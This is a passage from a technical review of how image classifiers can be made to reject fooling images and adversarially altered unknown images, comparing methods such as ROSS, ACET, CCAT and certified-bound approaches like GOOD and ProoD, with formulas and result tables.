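
where q is a level that 95% of known images exceed, and λ, set to 0.05, controls a bonus for stable scores. With q = 5 and m = 8, an image whose scores vary little (d = 0.1) gets 9.5, while one with d = 1 gets 8.15.

ROSS gives modest protection against these perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the maximum-softmax rule alone had ROC areas of 57.8%, 25.1% and 3.8% when unknown images could be changed by up to 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, respectively. The best version of ROSS had areas of 81.0%, 74.6% and 58.8%. At 8/255, with a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, it also accepted 82% of the altered unknown ones. With CIFAR-100 as the source of known classes, its ROC area at 8/255 was 44.7%, below chance.

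Most of the benefit seems to come from the median, not the stability bonus, at least on large images. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the median alone had an area of 84.18% and the full score 84.21%. Enevoldsen and colleagues found something similar when they used an image's response to an attack as a rejection score. The score reached 81%, compared with 83% for the maximum logit, and mostly repeated the information in that logit.

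In their main tests, Stoica and colleagues attacked the underlying score instead of the complete ROSS score. They also attacked the complete score, but that attack was weaker. This is not very reassuring, because a well-built attack on the complete score should do at least as well as one that ignores part of it.

The table compares the main results. The HALO averages are calculated from its separate figures for the same six datasets that ROSS used.

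| Detector | Known images | Unknown images | Largest change | Images altered | ROC area before | ROC area after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSS | CIFAR-10 | Six datasets | 8/255 | Unknown | 86.6 | 58.8 |
| HALO | CIFAR-10 | Six datasets | 8/255 | Unknown | 91.1 | 79.6 |
| HALO | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Both | 83.4 | 48.9 |
| AROS | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Both | 88.2 | 80.1 |
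| AROS | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Both | 74.3 | 67.0 |
| AROS | ImageNet | Textures | 4/255 | Both | 78.3 | 69.2 |

Judging by the first two rows, retraining the network scores about 20 points higher than adding ROSS to an existing one. AROS scores 31 points higher than HALO on the one pair of datasets they share, but the two groups used different networks and attacks, and neither tested the other's detector. Independent researchers should test this lead with their own attack before anyone relies on it.

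Results also depend on the task. *RODEO* (2025) reports a ROC area of 70.2% under a 1,000-step attack when a single CIFAR-10 class counts as known, but Mirzaei and Mathis measured 37.8% for the same method with all ten classes known and CIFAR-100 as unknown. A practical failure may also barely change the ROC area. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a strong attack reduced the area by only 6.72% but doubled the error rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

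### Photographs, digits and noise

The unknown images in these experiments are photographs of objects, places, textures and house numbers, and the handwritten digits of MNIST. None of the reported scores is for fooling images, whether they start from noise or not. Mirzaei and Mathis report results for "Gaussian noise", but they added the noise to photographs, which remained recognisable. The closest test of such images is still the search by Hein and colleagues that started from smoothed noise and defeated the maximum-softmax rule.

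These results are also hard to apply to fooling images because they assume a limit on the size of the change, which people making fooling images have no reason to respect. SPOOF, for instance, changes few colour values but can set each to anything between 0 and 255. A detector that withstood every change of up to eight brightness steps could still accept the resulting image.

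## Training classifiers on synthetic unknown images

An obvious response to fooling images is to add them to the training data under their own label. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with their evolved patterns, but it failed on MNIST and seemed to work on ImageNet.

### An extra class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns to fool a first network, put them in an extra class, and trained a second network on the enlarged dataset. They then repeated the evolutionary search against the second network. Half of the patterns in the extra class came from the last generation of each search and half from the first, when selection had hardly begun, so the class probably included many patterns that had never fooled any network.

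On MNIST, the first round added 6,000 patterns to the extra class, about as many as there are training images of each digit, and each later round added 1,000. By the fifteenth network, the extra class made up about a quarter of the training images. The median confidence of newly evolved patterns was still 99.15% on that network, compared with 99.99% on the original and 97.42% on the second. The median fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but both times it rose back above 97% in the next round. Each median covers 300 images, so these dips probably reflect differences between individual networks rather than lasting progress.

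On ImageNet, a single round of training cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The extra class had 9,000 patterns, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class. Without this imbalance, the training did not prevent fooling. The error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. To find out what the second ImageNet network had learned, they gave it 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, which come from the same kind of drawing program as the evolved patterns. The network put 45 in the fooling class, although it had never been trained on pictures like these. It had evidently learned to recognise the style of the drawing program.

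That explains the result on ImageNet but also makes it less impressive. A class that actually detects images drawn by this kind of program will catch new patterns from the same program, as well as pictures that people can recognise. It may not catch static from pixel evolution or images from gradient ascent. Nguyen and colleagues retrained and retested only with evolved patterns. In the later SPOOF experiments, an extra class gave only partial protection.

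Zuccarà, Fargetta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Adversarial Learning and Topology Augmentation for Open-Set Visual Recognition*, apply the same idea to open-set recognition in general. They first train a classifier on some of the classes of MNIST and ImageNet, and examine its accuracy on each class and how the classes cluster in its features. They then add a class of unrecognisable images made with NEAT, which evolves small neural networks and adds nodes as it goes, much as Nguyen and colleagues evolved their drawing programs. A new fitness function guides the search.

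Zuccarà and colleagues report that their method significantly improves recognition when unknown inputs are present. Their test set combined photographs or digits from unseen classes with the synthetic images. If the same generator produced the synthetic images for training and testing, some of the improvement could come from recognising the generator's style. Their abstract gives no figures and mentions no new search for fooling images against the retrained network, the test that the extra class failed on MNIST.

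### Generated images close to the known classes

Other methods fill the extra class with images that resemble the known classes. Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017), in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their generator takes a code for the desired class. Ge and colleagues give it mixed codes, such as 60% "3" and 40% "8", and keep the images that an ordinary classifier does not assign to the largest part of the mixture. They train a new classifier with these images as an extra class, and then apply OpenMax to it. (Their printed algorithm repeats the misprint in the original OpenMax formula.)

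In G-OpenMax, Ge and colleagues explicitly assume that unknown classes share properties with the known ones. For a system trained on letters, an unknown input is another letter or symbol. They do not consider images from other datasets, so static and abstract patterns are outside the problem they set out to solve.

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, start from a real training image x. An encoder E turns it into a short list of numbers, and a generator G turns such lists back into images. They then search for a list z that minimises

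$$\lVert z - E(x) \rVert^2 + \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{a_k(G(z))}\Big)$$

The first term keeps the new image similar to the original, and the second lowers the logits of all K known classes. The sum in the second term is the exponential Latent Cognizance score. With logits of 2, 1 and 0.1, the second term is 2.50, and an "unknown" class with a fixed logit of 0 would have a probability of 8%. If all three logits are −3, the term falls to 0.14 and the probability of "unknown" rises to 87%.

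Counterfactual images look like plausible digits or objects because the search is limited to images the generator can produce, whereas the pixel search used for fooling images can end in static. They also have low scores for every known class, while a fooling image has a high probability for one of them. Counterfactual images therefore provide training examples near the boundary of the known classes, but not in the distant regions where the network is confidently wrong.

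Neal and colleagues tested several methods on unseen classes from the same datasets. The table gives each method's area under the ROC curve as a percentage, averaged over five splits of the classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 67.7 | 88.6 | 97.8 |
| OpenMax | 69.5 | 89.4 | 98.1 |
| G-OpenMax | 67.5 | 89.6 | 98.4 |
| Counterfactual images | 69.9 | 91.0 | 98.8 |

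The gains are small. On CIFAR-10, each method's results varied by about four points between splits, more than the methods differed from each other.

Recent work still addresses unknown images close to the known classes. *Evolving from unknown to known* (2025) trains with virtual classes near the class boundaries to make the known classes more compact. *Known Meets Unknown* tries to reduce overconfidence on unknown images that resemble known ones.

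### Lowering confidence around noise

A classifier can also learn to reject unknown inputs without an extra class. Hein and colleagues train the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the known classes when the input is noise, so that a threshold on the highest probability will reject the noise. Half of each training batch consists of noise images. These are either uniform noise or training photographs with their pixels shuffled, and all are smoothed to create larger blotches.

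The simpler version, CEDA, penalises the network's confidence on the noise images themselves. The stronger version, ACET, first searches the neighbourhood of each noise image z for the point where the network is most confident, and penalises the confidence there. For photographs x with the correct label y, the training loss is the average of

$$-\ln p_y(x) + \max_{\lVert u - z \rVert_\infty \le 0.3} \; \ln \max_k p_k(u)$$

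The first term is the usual classification loss. The second takes a maximum over all images u whose pixel values each differ from those of z by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice, 40 gradient steps approximate this maximum.

On CIFAR-10, CEDA reduced mean confidence on noise to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. But after a 200-step search within the same limit of 0.3, mean confidence was 98.5% with CEDA and only 11.2% with ACET. Neither method noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

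Hein and colleagues also altered test photographs to fool the same networks. The table shows how well the highest softmax probability separates each kind of altered image from ordinary test images, measured as the area under the ROC curve in per cent. On ordinary networks, the area for altered noise was between 0.0% and 3.5%.

| Trained on | Altered noise, CEDA | Altered noise, ACET | Altered photographs, ordinary network | Altered photographs, CEDA | Altered photographs, ACET |
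|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8 | 99.2 | 35.8 | 54.9 | 69.2 |
| SVHN | 6.2 | 100.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2 | 99.9 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.5 | 99.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 26.7 |

Unlike the experiments of Katanyukul and Nakjai, this comparison uses the same measure for both threats. ACET rejected the altered noise almost perfectly but did much worse on the altered photographs, even though the search could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 in noise and only 0.1 in colour photographs. But ACET had been trained on this kind of noise and not on altered photographs, so the gap reflects the choice of training data as well as any inherent difference between the two threats.

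The improvement on photographs is more surprising, because adversarial images are close to real ones and the training lowered confidence only around noise. But an area of 51.2% on CIFAR-10 is no better than chance. ACET also did not improve detection of some unaltered photographs of unknown classes. With CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as unknown, the area was 85.6% for the ordinary network and 85.2% for ACET.

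Hein and colleagues repeated their test with brightened, clipped noise, which had fooled ordinary networks almost every time. With ACET, the share of images classified with more than 95% confidence fell to 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but it was still 50.2% on SVHN. These images are mostly white, unlike the smoothed noise used in training. Someone making a fooling image could start from any kind of noise and change it by more than 0.3.

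### Perturbed photographs and distal images

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) lowers a network's confidence around photographs instead of around noise. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct label with full confidence to every slightly altered photograph. It sets no target for larger changes, and Stutz and colleagues suspect that the network then extends its high confidence to inputs where it makes no sense.

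Their method, CCAT, makes the desired confidence fall as the perturbation r grows. For each altered training photograph, the target is a mixture of the correct label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all K classes, with weight 1 − λ, where

$$\lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert r \rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

Here $\lVert r \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value and ε is the limit on that change. A perturbation at a tenth of the limit gives λ = 0.35, so with ten classes the target probability of the correct label is 41%. At half the limit, λ is about 0.001, and the target is almost uniform. Stutz and colleagues expected networks to also have low confidence on images beyond the limit, including ones very different from any photograph.

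They tested this on distal images, which start from uniform random noise. A gradient search then raises the network's confidence in any class while changing each pixel value by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the colour datasets. CCAT's training includes no such images. The rejection threshold is set to accept 99% of the correctly classified, unaltered test images.

The next table compares the error rates for the two threats, in per cent. For perturbed photographs (or digits), the rate is the share of images passing the threshold that get a wrong label. For distal images, it is the share that the system accepts. The last two rows are for the neighbour-distance and Mahalanobis detectors from earlier sections, each added to an ordinary network.

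| Method | MNIST, perturbed | MNIST, distal | SVHN, perturbed | SVHN, distal | CIFAR-10, perturbed | CIFAR-10, distal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 87.1 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Adversarial training | 1.7 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 86.3 | 62.7 | 75.0 |
| CCAT | 7.4 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Neighbour distances | – | – | 91.0 | 8.6 | 99.0 | 0.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | – | – | 73.0 | 0.0 | 94.1 | 2.4 |

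(The article's running text gives 67.9% in place of 68.4% for CCAT on CIFAR-10.)

Whether distal images or perturbed photographs are harder to handle depends on the defence. CCAT and the two distance-based detectors rejected nearly all the distal images but let many perturbed photographs through with wrong labels. Adversarial training had the opposite result. On MNIST, it cut the error on perturbed digits to 1.7%, but the network accepted every distal image. A network seems to learn to reject noise when it is trained to be unsure about altered photographs, but evidently not when it is trained to label them correctly.

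The first error rate also includes ordinary classification mistakes, so the two rates do not measure exactly the same thing. If we count only successful attacks on photographs that the network had classified correctly, the error of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 falls from 62.7% to 47.6%, which widens its gap with the 75.0% for distal images. The correction is smaller for CCAT, so it cannot explain the difference between 68.4% and zero.

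CCAT's rates of zero are more convincing than the low rates of the distance-based detectors, because the search for distal images maximised the confidence that CCAT uses for rejection and ignored the scores that the other two detectors use. But the test on noise was easier to pass than the test on photographs. Stutz and colleagues attacked each photograph with seven methods and many restarts, and kept the worst result. Combining the attacks raised CCAT's error on SVHN to 39.1%, from 23.6% with the best single attack. For distal images, they used only a gradient search, which can stall when confidence is nearly flat around the starting point.

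Distal images are also a restricted kind of fooling image. On the colour datasets, the search for them could change each pixel value by less than eight brightness steps, while Katanyukul and Nakjai set no limit. CCAT's low confidence also doesn't always extend far. When the limit on perturbations to CIFAR-10 photographs doubled to 0.06, CCAT's error rose to 92.4%, about the same as the 93.7% for adversarial training. An unrestricted search from noise would test CCAT's resistance to fooling images much better.

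### Certified limits on confidence

A defence tested only against known attacks may prove weaker once someone finds a better attack. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) used stronger attacks to break two published defences against altered unknown images, and they describe ACET as robust only with qualifications. A certified bound doesn't depend on the choice of attack, because it limits the classifier's confidence on every image within a given distance of the original. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), most other defences lack such guarantees.

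Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compute the bound by interval bound propagation. They give every pixel value a range, such as 0.49 to 0.51, and work out the range of possible outputs at each layer. Suppose a unit adds twice its first input and subtracts its second, and the inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.3 and 0.5. The unit's output then lies between 0.3 (2 × 0.4 − 0.5) and 0.9 (2 × 0.6 − 0.3). At the last layer, this gives an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on the lead of class k's logit over class l's. For any altered image x′ within the limit,

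$$p_k(x') \le \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

where $u_{kk} = 0$. If no class can lead any of its nine rivals by more than 1, for example, no class can get more than 23%.

The training method GOOD lowers the guaranteed upper limit on a network's confidence around each photograph in a large unrelated collection. In one example, a GOOD network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its classes. The network was certified to give no class more than 22.7% confidence, even if every pixel value in the photograph changed by up to 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps. Another network, trained to have low confidence on unrelated photographs but without this guarantee, gave the original photograph low confidence, but a search within the same distance found an altered version on which it was overconfident.

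Some of the unrelated photographs showed CIFAR-10 classes, so requiring a certificate for every photograph would have lowered the network's confidence on real images of known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore enforced the strict limit only on the easier part of each batch, which was 80% in the version that certified the chimpanzee.

The intervals widen from layer to layer, so the bounds become loose in deep networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with similar networks. A year later, however, the same three researchers (Meinke and colleagues) described GOOD's accuracy of 91% as far below the best and said the method did not scale to ImageNet.

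Their second method, ProoD, leaves the classifier alone and certifies a separate, smaller network that estimates q(x), the probability that an image belongs to the known classes at all. If $c_k(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class k, the combined output is

$$p_k(x) = q(x)\,c_k(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

Since $c_k$ can't exceed 1, a certified upper limit Q on q(x′) keeps the final confidence at or below Q + (1 − Q)/K. With ten classes and Q = 0.1, the limit is 19%, even if an attack makes the classifier itself 100% confident. Because the limit doesn't depend on the classifier, the classifier can be as deep as necessary.

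Training treats known and unknown images as equally common, which tends to make q low for known images too. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant to the second network's output before it becomes a probability. This preserves confidence on known photographs but weakens the guarantee. In the example, adding 3 would raise Q from 0.1 to 0.69 and the limit on confidence from 19% to 72%.

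ProoD also avoids the overconfidence described by the ReLU scaling theorem. The weights into the second network's output are all negative, and the ReLU values they multiply are never negative. As an image is scaled up and these values grow, q falls towards zero and the combined probabilities approach 1/K. Like the theorem, this guarantee has little bearing on images with valid pixel values.

According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, an earlier method called CCU could also certify a limit on confidence around uniform noise, but its guarantees were weak when an attacker could change every pixel value slightly, and not meaningful for images close to the known classes. Azizmalayeri and colleagues judge that even at distances where certificates hold, certified detectors cannot yet compete with adversarially trained ones when each pixel value may change by 8/255.

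For fooling images, the larger obstacle is that each certificate covers only a neighbourhood of one image, so a search that starts from certified noise can leave that neighbourhood. Enlarging the neighbourhood to cover all fooling images would not work, because it would then include photographs of known classes. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.5 per pixel value around a uniform mid-grey image covers every possible image.
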